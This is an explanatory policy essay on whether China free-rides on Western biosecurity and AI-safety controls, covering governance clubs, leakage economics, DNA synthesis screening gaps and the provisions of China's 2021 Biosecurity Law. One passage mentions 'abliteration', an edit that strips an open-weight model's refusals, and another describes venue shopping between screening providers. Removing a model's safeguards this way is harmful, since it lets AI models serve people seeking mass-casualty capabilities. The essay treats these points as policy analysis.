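# Does China free-ride on biosecurity and AI safety, or regulate at home?

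## The dispute and the bodies China does and does not belong to

Western governments have begun to control biotechnology, in particular the ability to build or alter pathogens, and artificial intelligence (AI). In the worst case, either technology could cause mass casualties. Some of this work takes place in governance clubs, small groups of countries or firms that adopt common controls outside a universal treaty. China produces both technologies on a large scale but does not belong to the clubs discussed here. There are two competing claims about its position.

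According to the first, China free-rides by benefiting from safety that others pay for while contributing little itself. When a government makes its DNA companies check their customers, those companies bear the cost, but the lower chance of a pandemic benefits people in Chengdu as much as people in Chicago. The second and more serious part of the claim is that if a refused customer can buy from an unchecked supplier in China, the restriction loses some of its effect everywhere, which economists call leakage.

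The second claim is that China already regulates both fields at home, in places more strictly than its critics do. Its Biosecurity Law, a framework law on biological risk, has been in force since April 2021, and it wrote binding rules on algorithms before most other countries. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Sheehan (2023) objects to how foreign commentators treat these rules. Some dismiss them on the grounds that Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can ignore them at will. Others cite them mainly to argue about who will write the world's rules for AI. Sheehan grants that both views have some basis, but argues that the specific requirements still change how Chinese companies build their products.

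Both claims could be true. A strict rule that applies only inside China protects people there but may do nothing about an AI model or biological sample that leaves the country. Assessing a Chinese rule therefore means checking what it requires, whether officials enforce it and whether it covers exports. Its purpose matters too, because Beijing wrote many such rules at least partly to protect Communist Party rule.

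### Engineered pathogens, capable AI and the products that carry the risk

DNA and RNA, or nucleic acids, carry the genetic instructions of living things and viruses. Companies in the United States, Europe, China and elsewhere now make them to order. A customer sends a sequence as a digital file, and the company assembles the molecule chemically and posts it. Nearly all of this trade serves ordinary research and medicine, but someone who can order the parts of a virus does not need a sample of it. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues point out in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* that the technique has become much cheaper and more accessible, which makes it easier to acquire prohibited pathogens and toxins or to enhance an existing agent for use as a weapon.

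The usual remedy is synthesis screening, in which the provider compares each order with sequences of concern and checks who is placing it, but this works only where providers screen.

AI matters to biosecurity because a capable model may help a person plan, find or troubleshoot steps that would otherwise take years of training. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a commentary for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) counts AI-enabled risks among the biological threats that governments now face, alongside threats to agriculture and materiel. AI also poses a danger unrelated to biology. Increasingly autonomous systems might pursue aims their developers did not intend, and people might be unable to stop them. Specialists call this loss of control.

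Both dangers depend heavily on how a developer releases a model. Many leading American models run only on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training produced), run the model on their own machines and modify it. This helps researchers and small companies considerably. However, the developer cannot recall the files, and users can remove the safeguards, for instance through abliteration, an edit that suppresses a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models in this form, so the rules they face at home also affect people who don't use Chinese websites.

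### Where China is a member

China belongs to the universal bodies. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, on 15 November 1984. Both the treaty table in *China*, from the online policy and treaty database AMPEID, and *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, give this date. The ministry puts the number of parties at 189 in December 2025. According to NTI's *China Biological Overview*, China stipulated when it joined that the treaty bound it only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards an enemy whose armed forces or allies did not observe it.

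The convention has no inspectorate, and its 1972 text does not mention DNA synthesis. Alexanian and colleagues argue that it still covers synthetic DNA, because Article I applies to biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production". On their reading, Article III forbids states to transfer such material for weapons, and Article IV, which calls for any necessary measures at home, supports screening. The legal argument is good, but it leaves each government to decide which measures are necessary, so a country can be a member in good standing while screening very little. Among other recommendations, they call for the parties to recognise explicitly that screening fits the convention.

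UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires every state, including China, to maintain effective export controls that keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from non-state groups. It too leaves the details to national law.

China is also a member of the World Health Organization (WHO). The AMPEID table dates its signature to July 1946, before the People's Republic existed. The table also lists China as a party, from June 2007, to the International Health Regulations, the rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks. Since the United States left the WHO, China has been the largest payer of the organization's compulsory dues, although The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) adds that China's voluntary donations stayed low in 2025.

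### Where it is not

The main body for biological goods is the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which 42 states and the European Union coordinate export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes how it works. Participants keep five common control lists, which cover pathogens, toxins and dual-use biological equipment (equipment with both peaceful and military uses), among other things. They confidentially share intelligence on suspicious buyers. Under a "no undercut" policy, a government considering a sale that another participant has refused consults that participant before approving it.

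China does not participate in the Australia Group. The group's representatives held outreach talks with China in 2012–13, but these did not bring it closer to joining. Instead, China introduced three resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology at the UN General Assembly, in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many states saw them as an attack on export control groups, and no Australia Group participant voted for any of them.

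Membership is only partly Beijing's choice, though. The group admits new members by consensus, so a Chinese application would need the consent of the United States, Japan and India, among others. A state can, however, declare without anyone's permission that it will follow the group's guidelines and lists. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, but China has not. Russia is also outside the group.

The nearest equivalent for AI, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is much newer and looser. It came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promise to share information about serious incidents and to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with particular attention to loss of control and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Developers promise to have a way to shut down models within their control,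 and they acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models.

Counts of signatories differ because the list kept growing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments on the day of the meeting and remained open to endorsements. The Dutch government's version from a day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes China or any Chinese company.

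This absence alone means little. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, Google and Meta had not signed either, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, and that the text sets no shared limits on risk. The lists of signatories also do not show who was invited. China does not reject all AI declarations. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, it was among 58 countries that endorsed a statement on open and ethical AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). That statement was more about access, market concentration and sustainability than catastrophic risk, which may partly explain the difference.

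China could therefore be called a non-member producer, since its firms make goods that a club wants to control but its government has not accepted the club's rules. Because China is outside the Australia Group, it receives no confidential notice when a participant refuses a buyer, and it has not promised to consult before selling to that buyer. Its absence from the Paris Call matters less because the signatories have so far accepted few precise duties.

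China has its own export rules for dual-use biological items, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs traces to 2002. New regulations with a unified control list took effect in December 2024. A non-member can match, exceed or fall short of a club's controls, so we can't tell how strict China's controls are from its non-membership alone.

### How much China produces

Leakage is more than a minor worry in biotechnology, because China is a large producer. *The Wrong Lens* (Senz and Zhu, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Chinese companies originated 46 percent of the new drug molecules that entered human trials in the first half of 2025. China's share of industry-sponsored clinical trials rose from about 5 percent in 2013 to 18 percent in 2023. China's drug regulator counted 5,215 registered trials in 2025, more than double the number in 2020, according to *China's biotech boom* (Zhang,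 2026). Of these, 57.5 percent tested new drugs and the rest compared generic medicines with the originals.

Senz and Zhu warn that European observers rely too heavily on such figures. They add that Chinese industry insiders blame *neijuan* ("involution"), intense competition in which many firms pursue the same few opportunities, for a pipeline that is broad and fast but shallow. Drug trials are also only a proxy for the goods at issue here. They indicate a large base of laboratories, skilled staff and contract suppliers, but are little help in estimating how many of those suppliers handle dangerous sequences. The pipeline's shallowness offers little reassurance about security, because a person looking for an unchecked supplier needs one that is competent, not original.

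AI has no single figure of comparable quality. In 2023 Sheehan called China the world's largest producer of AI research, but that claim is old for this field, and research output is a poor guide to who builds the strongest systems. The supply of capable models that anyone can download is a better guide to leakage than the number of papers.

China's rise in AI has also led American companies and officials to accuse Chinese developers of copying US models, mainly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. People often confuse this complaint with the one about free-riding on safety. If the accusation is right, the Chinese firm is free-riding on American investment, because it saves money on research while the American firm loses some of its lead. But whether a model was distilled does not determine how good its safeguards are. The two complaints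 overlap only in that copying may spread a dangerous capability faster than the safeguards the original developer built around it. Otherwise, evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The BIOSECURE Act, a US measure on biotechnology, also addresses a concern separate from safety. Its supporters want to protect American supply chains from foreign adversaries, and their worry about dependence on Chinese suppliers would remain even if every supplier screened its orders perfectly.

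### Who writes the rules in China, and which of them bind

The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws in between. The Standing Committee adopted the Biosecurity Law on 17 October 2020. The law took effect on 15 April 2021 and was amended in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations and directs the ministries. The health ministry, called the National Health Commission, oversees laboratories that work with human pathogens. It also sits on the inter-agency body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention, together with the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, public security, agriculture and others.

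A different agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), leads on AI. It developed as a regulator of online content and is also an office of the Communist Party. Sheehan described it as the clear leader in AI governance but expected its position to weaken as the rules moved beyond content. Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which turns broad policy into standards and guidance that engineers can apply.

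The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes some terms in biosecurity and AI ambiguous. *Shengwu anquan* (生物安全) covers the prevention of laboratory accidents and of deliberate misuse, so the Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the 2021 statute the "Law on Biosafety and Biosecurity". In AI, a "security assessment" may concern dangerous capabilities, political content or both, and readers cannot tell which from the English translation.

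The documents these bodies issue differ greatly in force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding; ranks below only the constitution | Biosecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; must conform to the laws | Regulations on Export Control of Dual-use Items (2024) |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Binding in the agency's field; can create only lighter penalties by itself | Provisions on recommendation algorithms (2021) |
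| Standard | National standards authorities; TC260 drafts those on cybersecurity and much of AI | Mandatory in some cases, formally voluntary in most | Recommended national standards, marked GB/T |
| Guidance | Ministries, expert committees, TC260 | No penalty attaches to ignoring it | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (2021) |

English accounts tend to call both administrative regulations and departmental rules "regulations". China's rules on generative AI are departmental rules, two levels below the Biosecurity Law, so on paper biological risk has a stronger legal basis than generative AI.

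The lower ranks can matter more than the table suggests. A voluntary standard becomes hard to refuse once officials use it to decide whether a product may launch. Party documents are outside the formal ranking but often set the agenda for it. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee issued an outline that called, for the first time at that level, for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms by August 2021 and, with three other agencies, issued a binding rule by the end of that year. The Ethical Norms of September 2021 came from an expert committee under the science ministry. They state that humans should keep control over AI but set no penalty for developers who ignore them.

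## How a gap in China's rules would undo controls elsewhere

A lower risk of a pandemic is a public good, because one country can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and no country can be excluded from it. Economists expect people to contribute too little to such goods, because each can wait for others to contribute. How serious the shortfall is depends on how the contributions combine.

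### Sums of effort and weakest links

Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compares three rules for combining members' contributions to a public good. Under summation, everyone receives the total of the contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone receives only the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, the largest. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts the public goods that states supply in much the same way. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a short commentary from Resources, gives an example of each. The climate depends on total emissions, and a single country could deflect an asteroid. Smallpox eradication needed every country, because the last endemic case, in Somalia in 1977, could have kept the disease going.

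The theory separates the complaint that China free-rides on other countries' controls from the complaint that it undermines them. Under summation, where protection is the total of every country's efforts, a country can shirk and still enjoy most of what the others supply. It can't do so under the weakest-link rule, where protection depends on the country that does least, because its own slackness lowers the protection it receives. Hirshleifer therefore found that countries undersupply protection less severely in weakest-link cases than under summation. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in laboratory games.

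In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian models parties who each choose an effort x, at a cost of c per unit, and gain v if the system holds. Each party's expected payoff is P(F) × v − c × x, where F is the parties' combined effort and P(F) is the probability that the system holds. If F is the sum of their efforts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost (v/c) does all the work and the others free-ride. If F is the minimum, the weakest-link case, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the party with the lowest v/c sets the level for all. Effort can fall even lower, because a party that expects little effort from the others has no reason to try. Identical parties, however, can reach the best level for the group, no matter how many there are. China's effect on a weakest-link good therefore depends on whether Beijing values safety less than other governments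 do, or finds it more costly.

Synthesis screening comes close to a weakest-link good. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious buyer need not defeat the screening systems and can instead order from somewhere with weaker screening. Yet the paper also describes screening as one layer among several, alongside export licences, laboratory oversight and disease surveillance. Each layer misses some threats but catches others, so partial effort still helps. The first description fits a determined, well-informed buyer, who will look for the laxest supplier, and the second fits a careless one, who may give up at the first refusal.

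AI safety is more mixed. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats shared assessment standards as a matter of aggregate effort, basic safeguards and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, and technical breakthroughs as best-shot goods. A Chinese company that uses published safety research without adding to it is free-riding, but it harms nobody and may make its own models safer. Releasing a dangerous capability, by contrast, can harm others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each of several agents can act alone, the act happens more often than is best, even if all of them want the common good. A developer that misjudges the risk of an open-weight model can therefore release it even if every other developer would hold it back.

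### The leakage rate

Climate economists have a measure for controls that only some countries adopt. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works here:

leakage rate = risky activity gained outside ÷ risky activity prevented inside

Suppose providers in a governance club refuse 100 dangerous orders a year that they would once have filled, and suppliers elsewhere fill 30 of them. The leakage rate is 30 percent, and the club has stopped 70 orders from being filled. At 100 percent leakage the controls achieve nothing, and above that, more dangerous orders are filled than if the controls didn't exist.

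The models the IPCC reviewed gave carbon leakage rates from about 5 to 130 percent, depending on their assumptions. Rates based on historical data fall towards the lower end. IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage* reports averages of 25 percent from the International Monetary Fund and 13 percent from the OECD, which would leave most of the benefit intact.

This is less reassuring for biosecurity, because some dangerous orders could do far more harm than others, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Suppose 90 of the 100 refused orders came from careless researchers or curious amateurs, who gave up, and the other 10 from people intent on harm, who all found another supplier. The leakage rate would be only 10 percent, but nearly all of the danger would remain. A better measure would weight each order by the harm it might cause, though the data would be very hard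 to get.

### Why average coverage misleads

Suppose every provider refuses a dangerous order with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All k providers refuse with probability 0.8ᵏ, so a buyer who tries k of them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ᵏ. That is 20 percent with one provider, 49 percent with three and 89 percent with ten. Specialists call trying several providers like this venue shopping.

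An average refusal rate of 80 percent can also describe quite different markets:

| How the 80 percent arises | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider refuses independently with probability 0.8 | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| All providers apply the same test, so they accept or refuse the same orders | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Four in five providers always refuse, one in five never does, and the buyer knows which | 100% | 100% | 100% |

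Real markets lie between these cases. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) found that guidance from 2024 and 2025 agreed on five practices for checking customers, which should make refusals more alike, but that it remained unclear how much checking is enough. In the United States, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026), providers develop their own criteria for filling an order, so one may accept a customer whom another has refused.

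Uniform screening also has a weakness, because a buyer who finds a shared blind spot can exploit it anywhere, not only in countries with lax rules. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 providers sent a fictitious organisation enough fragments to reconstruct the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 tested members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members promise to screen orders.

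The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that firms with roughly 80 percent of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily, but Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Both figures can be right if the largest firms screen, and some of the others may screen without advertising it. A buyer trying to avoid screening needs only one willing supplier, so the number of providers matters more than their capacity, provided that the small ones can make the sequence in question.

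Reporting refused orders would considerably reduce a buyer's chance of success. Suppose half of all refusals lead to a report that stops the buyer. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.2, ends in a report with probability 0.4 and leaves the buyer free to try again with probability 0.4. Even with unlimited attempts, the buyer's chance of eventual success is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, instead of near certainty. US guidance encourages providers to report suspicious orders to the FBI but, as Seltzer and colleagues note, does not require it. The Australia Group's "no undercut" policy does something similar between governments, but China is not a member, so its officials might in good faith approve a buyer whom other governments had already turned away.

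### Three conditions for leakage through China

The leakage rate through China is the share of prevented activity that reappears there. It equals d × a × g, where d is the share of refused buyers who turn to China, a is the share of those buyers whom Chinese suppliers are able and willing to serve, and g is the chance that an order then passes whatever checks apply. If half of the refused buyers turn to China, suppliers can and will serve 60 percent of them, and half of those orders pass, the rate is 15 percent. The rate is zero if any of the three is zero, so leakage requires that refused buyers turn to China, that suppliers there serve outsiders, and that the rules or their enforcement have a gap.

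The text of a rule and records of licences, inspections and penalties can show a gap, but test purchases are better evidence because they reveal what suppliers do. Suppliers may screen orders even without a national rule. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call China the largest market without national screening guidance, but add that major Chinese providers attest to screening through the IGSC. For AI, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that development would move to an unregulated China, since binding Chinese rules on generative AI have required security assessments since 2023. This is a good answer to the fear that companies will relocate, but a weaker one to the fear of dangerous capabilities, because a Chinese security assessment may be mostly about political content.

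Access is easier to establish. Catalogues, shipping records and export licences show whether foreigners can buy a biological product, and anyone can check whether a model is available for download. Countries can also reduce leakage by setting conditions on access to their markets. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of synthetic DNA purchasing at 30 to 40 percent and argue that a US screening requirement would bind any foreign provider that wants those customers. But it would not cover a supplier that sells only within China or to third countries.

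Diversion is the hardest to observe. Direct evidence would show a Chinese supplier serving a buyer whom a provider in the club had refused. It might come from matched order records, a criminal case or a seized shipment. For AI, it might be records of an attacker switching to a Chinese model after an American one refused to help. Such evidence is rarely found. Seltzer and colleagues explain that nobody detects venue shopping when each provider monitors only its own orders. They propose a legally protected network in which providers would pool order data, partly to estimate how often it happens. Chinese firms might not take part because the two countries mistrust each other.

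Climate researchers have far better trade data, yet the review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* found mixed evidence on whether goods trade had shifted. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred, though a gap and open access do not prove that anyone has used them.

### China's interest in its own safety

A polluter keeps the profit from burning coal, while the whole world shares the damage. China would bear much more of the damage from a contagious pathogen, and would be hit first if the outbreak began there. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so if a pandemic's harm were spread evenly, a government that cared only about its own citizens would still count about a sixth of it. ChinaTalk makes the political argument that Xi Jinping does not want another Covid to come out of China. It also cites an estimate for the United Kingdom that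 each pound spent on screening averts £3.50 in losses. If screening is worth the money for a country of that size, it should be for China too.

On this view, China may not need a promise from Washington before it acts. ChinaTalk classes synthesis screening as demonstrated cooperation, in which each side does what it wants to do anyway and lets the other see it. It contrasts this with contingent cooperation, such as arms control, in which a side that keeps its word loses if the other cheats.

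The Chinese state has an interest in preventing a pandemic, but companies decide whether to fill DNA orders. Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA synthesis firm, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that providers that skip screening may win the order. A Chinese supplier bears almost none of the harm of a pandemic, so Beijing's fear of one protects people only if officials require firms to screen orders.

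The argument is also weaker where the harm would fall mainly abroad. A toxin does not spread from person to person, so a foreign buyer who misuses one is unlikely to hurt anyone in China. Harm from AI can also fall mainly abroad, for example when criminals use a model to attack another country's hospitals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that an AI system may cause harm outside the country where it was developed. In such cases China's incentives are much like a polluter's, since other countries bear most of the harm. Self-interest alone would lead China to set strict rules on what people inside the country can obtain and looser rules on exports.

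Pressure to move fast is a further difficulty, more for AI than for DNA. Screening adds little delay, since DNA orders take days and drug development takes years. A lead in AI, however, may bring military power or large profits. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which states hesitate to spend on safety because they fear rivals will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage.

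Fear of a shared disaster may not stop companies from racing. Normally, a company facing a risky investment has reason to wait, because if its rival goes first and fails, the rival bears the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that advanced AI removes this reason, because a catastrophe would also ruin the company that waited. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each pause, race or choose any speed in between. Once the leader's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Even so, under some assumptions about the risk and how heavily the firms discount the future, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever.

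These models describe idealised competitors, and other assumptions leave room for restraint, but the worry has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players, recruited mainly in South Africa and Poland, turned to unsafe choices when they fell behind. If governments behave similarly, the side that believes it is losing will feel the most pressure to make unsafe choices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. It adds that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

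## The 2021 Biosecurity Law

The Biosecurity Law gave laboratories and companies duties that serve China's interest in avoiding a pandemic. China already had nearly a hundred laws and regulations in this field but struggled to coordinate and enforce them, according to Huang's *Assessing China's New Biosafety Law*, a commentary for the newsletter Pandora Report. The new law put them under one framework of 88 articles. Some of its duties applied at once, while others could not apply until ministries issued lists, standards and regulations.

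### Origins in gene editing and Covid-19

Most accounts link the law to the first gene-edited babies, which the scientist He Jiankui created in 2018, and to Covid-19, which spread from Wuhan a little over a year later. Legislators had not made the law a high priority in their plan for 2018 to 2023, according to *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* (Haynes, 2021), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. International criticism of the gene-editing experiment raised the law's priority, and the pandemic then sped up work on it.

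The drafting records largely support this account, although the idea of a biosecurity law is older. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国生物安全法* (2020), the gazette text of the law with the drafters' reports, lists five biosecurity bills that 154 deputies proposed in the previous congress, whose term ended before the babies were born. Gao Hucheng, who presented the first draft in October 2019, did not name He Jiankui but did refer to recent misuse of biotechnology for which Chinese law lacked penalties, and to SARS, Ebola, African swine fever and laboratory leaks. Gao also told legislators that China lagged behind in biotechnology and should use the law to secure core technologies of its own, so the law promotes the industry as well as restraining it.

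The pandemic changed the text considerably. In April 2020 the drafters added active disease surveillance, a ban on concealing or delaying reports, and a duty to trace the source of an outbreak, citing problems that Covid-19 had exposed. The same revision introduced the three risk tiers for research and wrote Communist Party leadership into the draft, the latter following a speech by Xi Jinping that placed biosecurity within national security. In October 2020 the drafters made local governments responsible for controlling epidemics in their areas and raised several fines.

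### Scope and leadership

Article 2 applies the law to seven named fields and to "any other activity related to biosecurity", in the words of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024). The seven are:

- new epidemics among people, animals and plants
- biotechnology research and its applications
- pathogen laboratories
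- human genetic resources and other biological resources
- invasive species and biodiversity
- microbes' resistance to drugs
- bioterrorism and biological weapons

The law covers antibiotic use in hospitals, foreign snails in shipping containers and experiments on deadly viruses, so only some of it concerns catastrophic risk.

The law largely excludes the armed forces. Under article 87, the Central Military Commission makes separate rules for them, following the law's principles (official English translation, linked by NPC Observer). Article 86 keeps classified biosecurity information secret. These two articles limit how far the law can reassure foreign governments, and a civilian law cannot settle whether China complies with the Biological Weapons Convention. Huang notes that in 2019 the US State Department reported Chinese biological activities with possible military uses, which raised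 concerns about compliance.

Article 4 places biosecurity work under Party leadership. Article 10 gives decisions on strategy to the "central leading body for national security", which in practice is the Party's Central National Security Commission. That body sets up the National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism, which brings together the ministries of health, agriculture, science and technology, and foreign affairs, along with military organs (article 11). The mechanism has an office for daily work and an expert committee, and each province must establish its own mechanism. These bodies assess risks and press the ministries to act, but the ministries and their local offices carry out inspections and impose penalties.

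### Monitoring, reporting, review and emergency response

Articles 14 to 24 establish eleven national systems. They cover risk monitoring, risk assessment, information sharing, public information, official lists, standards, security review, emergency response, source tracing, controls on entry into China, and responses to incidents abroad.

Several of these would apply if, for example, a hospital saw a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. The hospital must report it promptly, and nobody may conceal, falsify or delay the report or tell others to do so (article 29). The health ministry must then convene experts and send their findings to the central security body and the State Council (article 30). Departments assess the risk and take control measures (article 15), and governments carry out their emergency plans (article 21). The coordination mechanism organises an investigation into the source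 (article 22). If the outbreak began abroad, customs can suspend the entry of people and goods, and the State Council can approve closing parts of the border (article 24).

Under article 20, ministries conduct security reviews of major biological projects and activities that may affect national security. The drafters created this general power by combining reviews of foreign investment in pathogen laboratories with reviews of genetic data sent abroad. The power may therefore be aimed more at foreign access than at dangerous experiments, although the wording is broad enough to cover both.

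Articles 25 and 26 allow inspectors to enter premises, question people, copy records, seal sites and seize equipment, according to the translation linked by NPC Observer. Inspectors must also record violations on a national credit information platform.

The reporting rules matter most to other countries, which benefit directly from an early warning. Article 8 gives everyone the right to report a threat to biosecurity. Huang sees this as a hopeful sign for whistleblowers such as Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom the authorities reprimanded for raising the alarm about Covid-19. But he notes that the law gives them no specific assurances. Article 17 forbids fabricating or spreading false biosecurity information, and article 73 allows the police to punish offenders. A doctor who warns colleagues before laboratory tests confirm an outbreak could still be punished if officials decide that the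 warning is false.

### Research tiers and permission

Chapter IV, on biotechnology, bears most directly on engineered pathogens. Article 85 defines biotechnology research broadly enough to include altering and synthesising organisms. Article 34 prohibits research, development and applications that threaten public health, biological resources or biodiversity, and requires permitted work to follow ethical principles. Each institution is responsible for the safety of its own work and must train staff, carry out follow-up inspections and report regularly (article 35).

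Article 36 classifies research and development as high, medium or low risk, according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. The ministries of science and technology, health, and agriculture must issue the classification standards and the lists of activities in each tier.

An institution planning a project would go through the following steps:

1. It decides which tier the project belongs to and watches for changes in the risk (article 37).
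2. For high or medium risk, it must be a legal entity established in China (article 38). An individual cannot do the work, and a foreign company would need a Chinese subsidiary or partner.
3. It assesses the risk and prepares a control plan and an emergency plan (also article 38).
4. It obtains approval from the authorities or files a record of the project with them.

The last step is ambiguous because article 38, in the translation linked by NPC Observer, requires high-risk and medium-risk work to take place "with approval or after being put on record in accordance with law" but does not specify which procedure applies to which tier. The natural reading is that high-risk work needs approval and medium-risk work needs only filing. The difference matters because officials can refuse an application for approval before the work starts, whereas a filing may only inform them of it. Low-risk projects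 need neither under article 38, though the general duties still apply.

Much also depends on the official lists, because without them each institution judges the risk of its own projects and has an incentive to choose a tier that spares it paperwork and delay. A careful university might still classify a project as high risk, but an inspector would struggle to prove that a less careful one had chosen the wrong tier.

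Article 40 sets stricter conditions for clinical research. New biomedical technologies must pass an ethics review, and qualified medical staff must carry out the procedures on people in a suitably equipped medical institution. The law's first draft would have treated all unethical biotechnology research as a danger to national biosecurity. Some legislators and departments objected that ethics and safety were separate questions, and the drafters changed the text. Article 41 requires ministries to follow up on a technology's risks after it comes into use. Article 39 requires buyers to register listed equipment and biological agents, and bars individuals from buying or holding them.

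### Fines, bans and prison terms

The maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million in 2021) applies to fewer research offences than summaries of the law suggest. The table lists the law's main administrative penalties, based on the translation NPC Observer links to.

| Conduct | Article | Fine in yuan | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, development or applications that the state prohibits | 74 | 1–10 million, or 10–20 times illegal gains if these reach 1 million | Confiscation; fines of 100,000–200,000 for the people responsible, and bans from ten years to life |
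| Research that breaks the national safety norms | 75 | 20,000–200,000, at officials' discretion | Warning; order to stop in serious cases |
| Pathogen experiments without the required approval or in too low a grade of laboratory | 76 | None | Warning; destruction or transfer of the microbes; dismissals if serious harm follows |
| Unregistered purchase of listed equipment or agents; a private pathogen laboratory | 78 | 100,000–1 million, at officials' discretion | Warning; confiscation of gains |
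| Collecting or storing human genetic resources without approval, or using them in unapproved international research | 79 | 500,000–5 million, or 5–10 times illegal gains above 1 million | Confiscation; five-year bans in serious cases |
| Collection or storage of these resources in China by foreign organisations, or their provision abroad | 80 | 1–10 million, or 10–20 times illegal gains if these reach 1 million | Confiscation |

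Once illegal gains reach 1 million yuan, the fine for prohibited research is a multiple of those gains, starting at 10 million yuan and reaching 20 million or more. This should deter a company that sells a banned service. The fine matters less to a researcher who seeks fame or scientific priority and earns nothing from the work, although a lifetime ban could end that person's career.

The 10 million yuan fine applies only to prohibited activities, though Haynes describes it as the penalty for violating biotechnology research regulations. An institution that ignores the safety norms for permitted research is ordinarily fined at most 200,000 yuan. The English translation gives the same range of fines for institutions that refuse to correct the problem or cause serious consequences, which is probably an error. Article 77 sets a minimum fine of 200,000 yuan for putting used laboratory animals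 on the market, equal to the maximum for an ordinary breach of the research norms. The fine for collecting genetic samples without approval can be 25 times as large.

The law therefore punishes the loss of genetic resources more heavily than carelessness in risky research. Surprisingly, article 76 also sets no fine for unapproved experiments on highly pathogenic microbes, which are among the most dangerous activities the law covers.

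Huang wrote that fines were the only penalties, but article 74 allows professional bans and article 82 refers serious cases to the criminal law. The first draft contained prison terms of its own. The drafters removed them in April 2020 to keep crimes in a single code, and left new biosecurity offences to Criminal Law Amendment XI, which took effect in March 2021. It created three main offences in this area:

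- illegally collecting China's human genetic resources or taking such material out of the country
- implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos
- illegally introducing, releasing or discarding invasive species

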